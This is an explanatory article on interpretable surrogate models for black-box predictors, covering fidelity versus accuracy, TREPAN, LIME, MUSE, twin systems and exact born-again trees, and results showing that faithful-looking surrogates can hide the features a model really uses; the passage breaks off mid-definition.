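# Explaining a Black-Box Algorithm with an Interpretable One, and Whether People Trust the Explanation

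## What it means to explain one algorithm with another

Lenders, courts and hospitals use predictive models whose workings nobody can follow from start to finish. One way to explain such a model is to offer a simpler algorithm that people can read, such as a short list of rules, to illustrate roughly how the model works. This practice belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people, and a frequent motive for it is trust. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) note in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that many researchers assume explaining a model will make people trust it more.

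Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, observe that an applicant whose loan is approved will probably never ask for a detailed explanation, while one who is turned down will want reasons. If the decision came from a neural network with a million weights, the lender has no reasons short enough to put in a letter. But it could send a one-line rule that gives almost the same decisions as the network. It isn't obvious what the applicant would learn from that rule, and working it out requires distinguishing several terms that people often confuse.

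### Black boxes, interpretable models and surrogates

A *black box* is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. A secret points system stops being a black box once its owner publishes it, but publishing a large neural network changes much less. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that one can account for everything such a model does in terms of its weights and still not understand the principles behind its behaviour.

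An *interpretable model*, or white box, is one that a person can read and follow in full, such as a short decision tree, a rule list or a small linear formula. Size matters as much as type. Burkart and Huber cite a demanding standard under which a person, given the input and the model's parameters, should be able to work through every calculation in reasonable time. A decision tree three levels deep meets this standard, but one with four thousand branches does not.

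A *surrogate* is an interpretable model offered to people as an explanation of a black box, which still makes the predictions. Burkart and Huber justify using surrogates on the grounds that interpretable models can be less accurate and less flexible than black boxes. Rudin disputes this premise. She argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data have meaningful features, in which case the lender could use the simple model and drop the black box.

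A *global surrogate* describes the black box over all inputs, and a *local surrogate* describes it near a single input. Local surrogates are useful because a simple model can rarely match a complicated one everywhere. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates this with linear models, which have difficulty approximating a whole black box but can come close over the right small region. However, a local surrogate for one applicant may be quite wrong about the next.

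*Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's outputs match the black box's outputs. *Accuracy* is how often a model's outputs match the truth. In Burkart and Huber's notation, b(x) is the black box's output on an input x, w(x) is the interpretable model's output, y is the true answer, and S measures the error between two values.

- To train an interpretable model in the ordinary way, one searches for the w that makes the average of S(w(x), y) as small as possible.
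- To fit a surrogate, one searches for the w that makes the average of S(w(x), b(x)) as small as possible.

The second line does not include the true answer y, so a surrogate can match a bad black box perfectly. The terminology in the literature is loose. For instance, *Understanding surrogate explanations* uses "fidelity" and "accuracy" interchangeably for the match with the black box.

### Ten loan applicants

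Suppose a lender's black box has processed ten applications, and a consultant proposes a surrogate with one rule: approve if yearly income is at least 40,000. As a trial, the lender lent to all ten applicants, whatever the black box had decided, so we know who repaid.

| Applicant | Income | Black box | Surrogate | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 22,000 | refuse | refuse | defaulted |
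| B | 27,000 | refuse | refuse | repaid |
| C | 31,000 | refuse | refuse | defaulted |
| D | 36,000 | refuse | refuse | defaulted |
| E | 42,000 | approve | approve | repaid |
| F | 47,000 | approve | approve | repaid |
| G | 52,000 | refuse | approve | repaid |
| H | 58,000 | approve | approve | defaulted |
| I | 66,000 | approve | approve | repaid |
| J | 75,000 | approve | approve | repaid |

The surrogate and the black box agree on every applicant except G, so fidelity is 9 out of 10, or 90%. The black box is wrong about B, G and H, so its accuracy is 70%. The surrogate is wrong only about B and H, so its accuracy is 80%. The surrogate is more accurate because it doesn't reproduce the black box's mistake on G.

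With only two possible outputs, one model is right and the other wrong whenever they disagree, so at 90% fidelity their accuracies can differ by at most ten percentage points. But high fidelity doesn't guarantee that either model is accurate. If the black box is right about three people in ten, a surrogate with 90% fidelity might be right about only two. The 90% figure also applies only to these ten people. The same rule would agree with the same black box less often on another ten that included more applicants like G.

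Suppose the black box has no income field. It uses the applicant's existing debts and the number of months in their current job. The income rule matches its outputs so well because people who have held a job for years tend to earn more. G earns 52,000 but started work last month. Fidelity is still 90%, yet a letter telling A that her income was too low would give a reason that played no part in the decision. If she responded by moving to a better-paid job, she would reset the count of months that the black box uses.

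A *faithful explanation* gives the reasons the black box actually used, which the income rule does not do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case when the reader is a judge. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any simplification loses something. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses both terms and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) likewise asks for explanations that correctly reflect how a system produced its output,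 but it calls this principle "explanation accuracy", which gives "accuracy" yet another meaning.

### Three ways to get the simpler model

The consultant could have obtained the rule "approve if income is at least 40,000" in three ways, and what the rule means depends on which one it was.

One way to explain a black box is to train a readable model to reproduce its outputs. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) do this with loan-scoring models in *Distill-and-Compare* and call the result a mimic model. Other examples are extracting a decision tree from a neural network and LIME, a popular method that fits a small model around one input. Anyone who offers such a *fitted surrogate* as an explanation is claiming that its outputs match the black box's to a stated degree, on a stated range of inputs. Anyone with a file of inputs and outputs can check that claim.

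The claim does not extend to reasons. Geiger and colleagues note that LIME would give the same explanation for two black boxes with identical outputs but different insides. Inferring matching reasons from matching outputs requires a further premise, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature relies on this premise. The income rule is a small example in which nearly matching outputs mislead.

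Alternatively, she may have trained a readable model on the same applicants' records, with repayment as the target, without ever looking at the black box. She may then have presented it as an *analogy*, reasoning that the network was trained on these data too and so probably does something similar. For the ten applicants above, the income cut-off that best predicts repayment and the one that best reproduces the black box both fall between 36,000 and 42,000. Both methods could therefore produce the same rule, and a reader could not tell which she had used.

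The analogy, however, shows only that the task can be done in a readable way. It gives no information about this particular black box until somebody compares the two. Tan and colleagues also train a model of this kind on the true outcomes. They state explicitly that it is not a mimic and use it for contrast. Where it differs from the mimic model, the black box may be departing from what the outcomes support.

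The most ambitious option is to propose that the network itself runs the rule as its algorithm. The central question for Geiger and colleagues is when a transparent algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a black box's low-level details. Matching outputs cannot answer this question, so researchers change the network's internal activity. Suppose the lender's network does receive income after all, and the proposed algorithm first works out whether income reaches 40,000, then decides on that alone. A researcher runs the network on applicant J and records the activity at the place where this yes-or-no value is supposedly stored. She then runs it on A and overwrites the activity at the same place with J's recording. If the proposal is right, the output for A should change to "approve". If it stays at "refuse", either the algorithm or the place is wrong, however well the rule predicts decisions.

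The share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree gives a graded score. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the algorithm an exact abstraction of the network at 100% and an approximate one below that. Making the stronger claim requires intervening on the network's internals, which an outsider auditing a secret model cannot do.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes similar levels of agreement between language models. It asks when researchers may draw conclusions about a closed model from studying one with public weights. The substitute models are not readable, so they are not surrogates as defined above, but the same question arises of how strong the match is. The paper tests separately whether two models agree in their outputs, whether they respond alike when parts of the input are deleted, and whether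 their internals respond alike to the same deletions. Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next.

### Stated trust, reliance and warranted trust

Researchers also use "trust" to mean several things. *Stated trust* is the trust people report, on a rating scale or in a yes-or-no answer. *Reliance* is how far people follow the model's advice. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue for keeping the two apart because trust is an attitude, which a questionnaire can capture, and reliance is behaviour, which an observer can measure directly.

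One such measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. If a loan officer puts the risk of default at 20%, sees the model's figure of 40% and settles on 30%, she has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The attitude she reports on a questionnaire could differ from this behaviour. She may rate the model highly and still check every file because an error would be expensive, or think little of it and follow it anyway because she has sixty files to clear by noon. Scharowski and colleagues list workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task among the factors that affect whether people's behaviour matches their attitude.

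Neither measure shows whether the trust is deserved. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call trust *warranted* when it is caused by the model's trustworthiness, and they illustrate this with a polished user interface. A company with a large budget may build both a good model and a polished interface, so people who trust the model because of its interface will often be right. But their trust would not change if someone damaged the model and left the interface alone, so it is unwarranted even while the model is good. This definition suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly distinguishes warranted from appropriate trust, since trust can be at the right level for the wrong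 reason.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues argue that trust in a model is always trust that it will do some particular thing, which experimenters have to name, and that trust exists only where the person has something to lose. On their account, asking volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

An explanation can therefore succeed by lowering trust. Visser and colleagues describe two errors: overtrust, where people rely on a system when they should not, and disuse, where they fail to rely on it when they should. If a surrogate exposes a foolish rule and a loan officer stops following the black box as a result, the surrogate has prevented overtrust. Researchers who counted only increases in trust as success would record this as a failure.

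### Trusting the surrogate and trusting the black box

A reader can trust a surrogate to describe the black box correctly without trusting the black box to make good decisions, and vice versa. An officer might accept the income rule as a true description and trust the black box less for it, because a single income threshold seems a crude way to lend money. Her colleague might doubt the rule but still trust the black box after watching it perform well for years.

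Rudin argues that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so one cannot trust the explanation, and therefore cannot trust the black box either. The first conclusion follows if the reader cannot tell which 10% is wrong. The second follows only if the reader's trust in the black box depends on the explanation. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues describe another source of trust, which they call extrinsic, that comes from observing how a model behaves under a sound evaluation. The colleague with years of results already has some extrinsic trust.

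Readers may also trust the black box without good reason because they trust the surrogate. The income rule is short and sensible, and it was right about eight applicants in ten. A reader who mistakes it for the black box's own reasoning may assume the black box is equally sensible and accurate, but the black box was right about seven in ten and never used income. Readers cannot be expected to catch this mistake by inspecting the rule. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an interpretation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the interpretation.

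How convincing people find a surrogate is therefore no evidence that it is faithful. We need to ask separately when such an explanation is true of the black box, and whether people who see it trust the explanation, or trust the black box more because of it.

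## How an interpretable surrogate is built

Anyone building a surrogate has to choose which inputs to try on the black box, what kind of readable model to fit, and how much fidelity to give up to keep that model short. Two consultants could therefore produce different surrogates for the same lender's black box, even if both followed published methods without error. The applicant who reads the finished rule usually sees none of these choices. Methods also differ in the access they need, from a file of past decisions to the full contents of the model.

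### Extracting a decision tree

In the most direct method, the consultant takes the lender's old records, replaces each recorded outcome with the black box's decision, and trains a decision tree on the result. A tree-growing algorithm looks for the yes-or-no test that best separates approvals from refusals, splits the applicants by that test, and repeats the search within each group. Each split leaves fewer applicants for choosing the next test. With 1,000 applicants and even splits, a group contains only about 31 people after five tests. The consultant can get more data by making up applicants and running them through the black box, because the tree only has to imitate its decisions. An analyst who wanted to predict repayment would have to wait for more loans.

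Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built their TREPAN algorithm on this idea in the mid-1990s. It works as follows.

1. TREPAN runs every training example through a neural network and keeps the network's output as the label.
2. It picks the leaf where another split could raise fidelity most. A leaf's score is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf that receives 10% of applicants at 60% fidelity scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. It takes priority over one that receives 60% of applicants at 95% fidelity, which scores 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.
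3. If too few examples reach that leaf, TREPAN generates more that pass all the tests on the way there, and the network labels them. In the experiments, at least 1,000 examples stood behind every split.
4. It chooses a test. This can take the form "at least two of these three: under six months in the job, debts above 10,000, no savings".
5. It stops splitting a leaf once it is very likely that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same label from the network. It stops altogether at a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

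Craven and Shavlik tried this on four tasks, with small networks of at most 40 hidden units. Fidelity on unseen examples ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. On a heart-disease task, the network classified 84.5% of patients correctly and the extracted tree 81.8%. A tree that the standard algorithm C4.5 grew from the true diagnoses classified only 71.0% correctly. Because the extracted tree was nearly as accurate as the network, a hospital might reasonably replace the network with the tree, as Rudin would recommend.

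The made-up inputs can be unrealistic. TREPAN draws each feature separately, according to how often its values occur in the training data, so it can generate a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The tree then has to match the black box on people who don't exist, which may make it match less well on real people. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) reduces this problem by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the training data and sampling from that. The generated inputs then cluster roughly where real ones do, although the features still vary independently within each cluster.

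Bastani and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the one the same step-by-step procedure would grow with unlimited samples. This does not guarantee high fidelity, because even that tree could match the black box poorly if the size limit is tight. Their trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard algorithm, in all twelve comparisons, by margins that ranged from small to large. For a model of prostate cancer, their tree had a fidelity of 0.900 and CART's had 0.818, measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

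In the same paper, Bastani and colleagues measured how much the tree depends on chance. They extracted ten trees from one black box that predicts diabetes risk and counted how often two trees had the same test in the same place. The trees agreed on 52% of tests with 2,000 samples per split and 67% with 20,000, compared with 22% and 25% for an older extraction method. Even with 20,000 samples, then, running the extraction again would change about a third of the tests. The black box was also a poor predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the true outcomes, so a tree with high fidelity would have reproduced most of its mistakes.

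A reader can see the whole surrogate in an extracted decision tree, and can explain a single decision by following one path through it. To build the tree, the builder only needs to be able to query the black box on many inputs of their choice and see its outputs.

Trees remain a standard choice. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) describes them as widely used global surrogates, and *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) says that learning a surrogate tree and reading off the path is a widely studied method. Researchers have since improved the original algorithms in several ways.

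- Finding the best possible tree is computationally hard, so TREPAN and its successors pick one test at a time and never reconsider. Exact algorithms can now find optimal trees for some problems. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that these algorithms would yield surrogates if one swapped the true labels for the black box's outputs.
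- *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) updates TREPAN for language models of the BERT family. Its algorithm calculates how many samples and tests it needs to guarantee, with high probability, that the tree's error stays below a chosen bound.
- *ReasonX* (2026) works with surrogate trees that carry a separate fidelity figure at each leaf.

Knowing the fidelity of each leaf helps readers judge where the surrogate is likely to be wrong. An overall fidelity of 90% could mean 97.5% for four-fifths of applicants and 60% for the rest, and a reader in the second group would want to know that.

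### LIME: a small model around one input

An applicant who wants to know why they were refused may have little use for a whole decision tree. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, runs them through the black box, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

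LIME first redescribes the input as a list of components that are either present or absent. For a text these are words, which it can delete. For an image they are patches, which it can grey out. Write b for the black box, x for the input and g for a candidate surrogate. LIME then looks for the g that minimises

L(b, g, π) + Ω(g)

The first term, L, measures how badly g matches b near x. It is the sum, over all altered copies z, of π(z) × (b(z) − g(z))². The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and x grows. The builder sets the width σ, and a smaller σ makes the weight shrink faster. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it zero for models that use at most K components and infinite for all others, so K caps the length of the explanation.

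Applicant G from the earlier example earns 52,000, started a job last month, and was refused. Suppose the black box gives a risk score from 0 to 1 and refuses anyone above 0.5. Suppose also that the explanation uses two components, "new job" and "existing debts", both present for G. Each can be present or absent, so there are four possible versions of G. Let D be the number of components changed from the real G, and let σ be set so that one change halves a version's weight.

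| Version of G | New job | Debts | Risk score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Settled job | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Debts cleared | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Both changed | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.0625 |

Let K be 1, so the surrogate may use one component. If it uses "new job", its best prediction for versions with a new job is the weighted average of 0.90 and 0.75, which is 0.85. For versions with a settled job it is the weighted average of 0.60 and 0.15, which is 0.55. The weighted error comes to about 0.019. A surrogate that used "debts" would have an error of 0.050, so LIME keeps "new job" and reports

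risk = 0.55 + 0.30 × (new job)

The surrogate changes with the builder's settings even if the black box stays the same. If the builder weights all four versions equally, the surrogate becomes 0.375 + 0.45 × (new job). It puts G's risk at 0.375 with a settled job, which is below the threshold, so a reader would conclude that staying in the job for a while is enough. The black box would still refuse G, at 0.60. If the builder instead keeps the original weights and raises K to 2, the surrogate becomes roughly 0.38 + 0.34 × (new job) + 0.19 × (debts), and G learns for the first time that debts matter. This version fits well near G, but it still puts the risk at 0.38 when both the job and the debts change, while the black box gives 0.15.

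Real inputs have too many components to try every combination, so LIME samples combinations at random. It uses Lasso, a regression method that drives most weights to zero, to pick the K components. It then fits their weights by least squares, counting close copies more heavily, as in the formula above. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a thousand-tree forest took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Because the samples are random, a second run can give a somewhat different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty.

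The surrogate gives the user a short list of components with positive or negative weights. In one illustration from Ribeiro and colleagues, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The builder needs only the black box's outputs, but besides σ and K, someone has to choose the components and decide what "absent" means. Deleting a word is straightforward, but giving G a "settled job" requires picking a number of months. The chosen components also can't express some kinds of behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain. They suggest estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the sampled copies and showing the user the estimate.

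### Choosing which cases to show

Ribeiro and colleagues separate trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Explaining one refusal does little to help someone decide whether to deploy the model, and nobody will read thousands of explanations. Their companion method, SP-LIME, picks a small set of cases that together cover the components the black box relies on most.

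SP-LIME explains every available case, then gives each component an importance equal to the square root of its total weight across all the explanations. The value of a set of cases is the summed importance of every component that appears in at least one of their explanations. Suppose SP-LIME has explained three applicants, with all weights equal to 1. The first explanation contains job and debts, the second only job, and the third only postcode. Job appears twice, so its importance is √2 (about 1.41), and the other two components each have importance 1. If the reader has time for two cases, SP-LIME starts with the first applicant, whose value is 2.41. The second applicant would then add nothing and the third would add 1, so it picks the third.

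Picking the most valuable next case each time gives a set worth at least 63% of the best possible one. The method favours components that matter in many cases. A component that decides only a handful of applications has low importance and may never appear when the budget is small, even if an auditor would most want to know about it.

LIME is still the usual example of a local surrogate. Both *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* and Vidal and Ferry's 2026 survey present it that way.

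### MUSE: rules inside rules

A set of LIME explanations does not say which of them applies to a new applicant. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, raise this objection and propose a global surrogate whose rules state where they hold. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, developed it into MUSE. The outer conditions of a MUSE explanation divide people into groups, and the inner rules describe the black box's decisions within each group. For the lender, it might look like this:

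- If the applicant has been in the job for less than six months: refuse if debts exceed 5,000, and approve if they do not.
- If the applicant has been in the job for six months or more: refuse if debts exceed 20,000, and approve if they do not.

MUSE assembles such rules from a pool of candidate conditions that occur often in the data. It balances three conflicting goals. It measures *fidelity* by counting the cases where a rule's label differs from the black box's, with fewer being better. *Unambiguity* means that as many cases as possible fall under some rule and as few as possible under more than one. *Interpretability* means few conditions in total and little overlap between the features in the outer conditions and those in the inner rules. The builder sets a weight for each measure and hard limits on the number of rules, their length and the number of groups.

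The weights given to rule length and to disagreement with the black box can decide which explanation is chosen. Suppose one rule set has 4 conditions and disagrees with the black box on 10 cases, and another has 15 conditions and disagrees on 4. If each condition and each disagreement adds one penalty point, the short set has the lower total, 14 against 19. If each disagreement adds three points instead, the long set has the lower total, 27 against 34. Neither setting is wrong, and the user may never learn which one the builder chose.

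Finding the best rule set is computationally hard, so MUSE improves a set step by step and guarantees a score of at least about one-fifth of the best possible. The guarantee is almost no evidence of fidelity, because of how fidelity is scored. To keep scores positive, Lakkaraju and colleagues subtract the number of disagreements from a very large constant, the number of cases multiplied by the number of possible pairings of outer and inner conditions. With 100 candidates at each level, the constant is 10,000 times the number of cases. Ten rules can produce at most ten disagreements per case, so any set of ten rules, however bad, gets at least 99.9% of the available points for fidelity. Users can judge fidelity from the measured rate of agreement instead.

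MUSE needs less access to the black box than TREPAN or LIME. It needs only a file of cases with the black box's labels, so an auditor who cannot send queries could still use it. It also lets the user choose the features that define the groups. A doctor studying a model that predicts depression can ask how it behaves for patients with different exercise and smoking habits, and MUSE will build its outer conditions from those features. The explanation is easier to use for that question, but someone who asked about other features would get different rules for the same model. Builders can also abuse the method, and *How do I fool you?* (2019) adapts MUSE to generate deliberately misleading explanations.

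Some people will fit no rule, and MUSE gives them the label that the black box assigns to most such cases. Others will fit two rules that conflict, and MUSE follows the one that agrees with the black box more often. Neither convention appears in the rules themselves.

### Twin systems: explaining by similar cases

Case-based reasoning handles a new case by looking up the most similar old ones, much as estate agents often justify a price by pointing to what similar houses nearby sold for. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, pair a neural network with such a system. The network makes the prediction, and its "twin" supplies past cases as the explanation.

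Their definition has five parts. There are two techniques, they run as separate modules, and both use the same dataset. The builder extracts feature weights from the network, which measure how much each feature affects its output, and the twin uses these weights to search for similar cases. Finally, the network is responsible for accuracy and the twin for interpretability.

The feature weights make the twin an explanation of the network rather than just an analogy based on shared data. Suppose two past applicants resemble G. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first differs from G by 0.1 in job length and 0.6 in debts, and the second by 0.5 in job length and 0.1 in debts. If both features count equally, the squared distances are 0.37 and 0.26, so the twin shows the second applicant. If the network's weights are 0.8 for job length and 0.2 for debts, the distances become 0.08 and about 0.20, so the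 twin shows the first.

The result therefore depends on how the builder extracts the weights. Some methods produce one set for all inputs, and others produce a new set for each. Keane and Kenny found 21 earlier systems of this kind but very few papers that seriously examined which weighting method to use. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) compared several methods in two experiments. Kenny and Keane's own method, which uses each feature's contribution to the network's output, performed best. They report that the best results came from computing those contributions with DeepLIFT, which traces an output back through the network's layers and so requires access to the network's internals. A builder without that access could use an older method that estimates the weights by perturbing the input, much as LIME does.

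A twin system shows its user actual cases, which can reveal things a rule would hide. In one example, a network reads a handwritten 6 as a 0. The twin retrieves training images that look like sixes but are labeled "0", which suggests that the fault is in the data. However, the user has to work out alone what the retrieved cases have in common with the new one. Keane and Kenny concede that this becomes difficult when each case has thirty or more features, and suggest showing only the five most predictive. In a bank or a hospital, the retrieved cases would also be other people's records.

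*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) extends the approach to counterfactual cases, which are similar to the new case but get a different output, and to semi-factual cases, which differ noticeably from the new case but get the same output. A counterfactual case for G would be a similar applicant whom the lender approved.

### Surrogates written by a language model

A builder can also delegate the whole job to a language model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave GPT-6 Astra a tool that returned only a clinical model's predictions, and told it to write down what the model computes. The 32 clinical models all predicted death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. The language model designed its own queries, with a median of 12 calls to the tool in each 16-minute run. It then wrote a formula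 of linear terms, terms that take effect only above some threshold, and products of two variables.

The formulas matched the black boxes closely. Their average R², where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.976, compared with 0.959 for conventionally fitted surrogates. Neural networks were the hardest to match. In a side test on two of these networks, giving the language model the weights as well as query access raised the average R² only from 0.947 to 0.951, so querying alone was nearly as good as full access for this purpose.

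The conventional surrogates had 42 terms, though, and the language model's had a median of 128. Some of the gain in fidelity may come from the extra length. Nobody could work through 128 terms by hand in reasonable time, so these formulas are barely interpretable by the strict standard that Burkart and Huber cite. Liu and Yang did not cap the length, and a fairer comparison would hold it fixed.

### Requiring an exact match

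All the surrogates so far are approximate, and their builders check them on a finite set of inputs. Other researchers look for a surrogate that gives the same output as the black box on every possible input. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) do this for forests, black boxes that combine the votes of many decision trees, by searching for the smallest single tree equivalent to the whole forest. They call such a tree "faithful", meaning that its outputs always match the forest's (100% fidelity), not that it gives the forest's reasons.

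An exact match is possible because a forest uses a finite number of thresholds. If the lender's forest uses three thresholds for income and three for debts, these thresholds divide the space of possible applicants into 4 × 4 = 16 boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same decision. A tree that matches the forest on all 16 boxes therefore matches it for every applicant. The algorithm finds the shallowest such tree recursively. A region where all boxes have the same decision needs no test. For any other region, the algorithm tries every threshold, finds the depth of the shallowest tree for each side, and keeps the threshold that minimizes the larger of the two depths. It stores the result for each region to avoid computing it again.

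The number of regions makes the problem difficult. The lender's 16 boxes form 100 rectangular regions, but ten features with nine thresholds each produce 10 billion boxes and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ regions. Vidal and colleagues use shortcuts to skip most of the regions and solve the problem for many datasets of practical size, but they prove it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

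Even checking whether a finished surrogate exactly matches the forest is NP-hard. The proof uses 3-SAT, a hard logic problem, which can be written as a list of m requirements that an applicant can each meet in any of three ways, such as "owns a home, or has a guarantor, or has no debts". For each requirement, the forest has a small tree that votes to approve if the applicant meets it. It also has m − 1 trees that always vote to refuse, so by majority vote it approves an applicant only if all m requirements are met. The surrogate "refuse everyone" matches this forest exactly if, and only if, no possible applicant could meet all the requirements, and determining that means solving the 3-SAT problem. Testing millions of applicants without finding a disagreement would not settle it, because the one exception might be an applicant nobody tried.

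The difficulty of an exact match depends on the kind of black box. Two single trees are easy to compare leaf by leaf. For neural networks, Vidal and colleagues consider an exact match usually impossible, and the replacement models that researchers build for language models are approximate too. An exact surrogate for a forest may be too big to read. Its depth can reach the sum of the depths of all the forest's trees, so ten trees of depth three could in the worst case require a tree of depth thirty, although the results are usually much shallower. The builder cannot shorten the tree without giving up the guarantee of an exact match. Because the method starts from the forest's thresholds, the owner has to hand over the entire model.

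One compromise is to require an exact match only in a region that matters. Vidal and Ferry point out that the born-again method can work on a single box-shaped region, or only on regions that contain real data. They also describe similar work on shrinking forests, though a smaller forest is not yet a readable surrogate. A 2025 method by Emine and colleagues repeatedly searches for an input on which the small and original forests give different predictions, corrects the small one, and stops when no such input exists. Yajima and Matsui (2026) require a match only on inputs that resemble the data, and Akkerman and colleagues (2026) require it only where, in addition, the original forest's prediction is high-confidence. Both changes allow smaller forests, but the guarantee no longer covers unusual applicants or, in the second case, borderline ones, who are perhaps the most likely to ask for an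 explanation.

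## What agreement in outputs can and cannot prove

The income rule from the loan example had 90% fidelity and gave a reason that the black box never used. Even a surrogate with 100% fidelity can give the wrong reason, and there is a short proof of this.

### A perfect match with the wrong reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani give the proof in *How do I fool you?*. In their setup, users expect a model to use *desired* features, object if it uses *prohibited* ones, and don't mind whether it uses the rest. The proof uses one desired feature, x₁, and one prohibited feature, x₂, which always have the same value. The black box outputs 1 if x₂ is at least zero, and the surrogate outputs 1 if x₁ is at least zero.

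For the lender, let x₁ score an applicant's repayment record and x₂ their neighbourhood, with zero as the average for each.

| Applicant | Repayment record (x₁) | Neighbourhood (x₂) | Black box (uses x₂) | Surrogate (uses x₁) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | −1.2 | −1.2 | refuse | refuse |
| L | −0.3 | −0.3 | refuse | refuse |
| M | 0.4 | 0.4 | approve | approve |
| N | 1.7 | 1.7 | approve | approve |

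The two models agree on these four people and on everyone else in the population, so fidelity is 100%. A regulator who saw only the surrogate would conclude that the lender rewards good repayment records, when in fact it decides by neighbourhood. Checking accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference either, because in the proof the black box also predicts every outcome correctly.

Telling the models apart requires an applicant whose two scores differ. For example, the surrogate approves someone with a repayment score of 0.4 and a neighbourhood score of −0.3, but the black box refuses them. Nobody like this exists in the population, so no file of past decisions, however long, contains such a case. MUSE works from such a file and would never find the difference. A consultant who can send made-up applicants to the black box needs only one query to find it. The unrealistic applicants that TREPAN generates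 would help here because they would reveal which feature the black box uses.

Agreement on every possible input, including the made-up ones, would prove that two models depend on the same features, because changing one feature alone, such as the neighbourhood score, would change one model's output exactly when it changed the other's. The models could still compute the answer differently, as a forest and its born-again tree do.

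If the two scores have always been equal, someone who only wants to predict who will be refused doesn't need to know which one the black box uses. But it matters a great deal to applicant L. If the black box uses the neighbourhood score, she might spend a year improving her repayment record, stay in the same neighbourhood, and be refused again. The two scores could also differ if the lender expanded into another city. And many people would object to a lender that decides by neighbourhood, even if no individual decision would change.

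An unfaithful surrogate can also make a black box look worse than it is. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether someone will be arrested again, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate could match such a model fairly well by predicting arrest for black defendants. She thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with those two features.

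### When a misleading surrogate is sure to exist

Two features rarely have the same value for every person, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. They assume a simple kind of user, who trusts the black box if the surrogate is *acceptable* and its fidelity is high enough. An acceptable model uses the desired features and none of the prohibited ones. The black box B is not acceptable, so a user who could read it would reject it.

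Write L for the share of cases on which two models disagree, which is one minus fidelity. The result uses four quantities:

- L(E, B) is the error of E, the best readable surrogate of any kind.
- ε_R, the *restriction error*, is the share of cases on which B disagrees with B₊, the closest acceptable model. B₊ need not be readable. If ε_R is small, the permitted features contain nearly all the information that B gets from the prohibited ones.
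- ε_A, the *acceptability gap*, is the extra error from requiring a readable surrogate of B₊ to be acceptable too. It is L(E₊, B₊) − L(E′, B₊), where E₊ is the best acceptable surrogate of B₊ and E′ is the best of any kind. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gap negative.)
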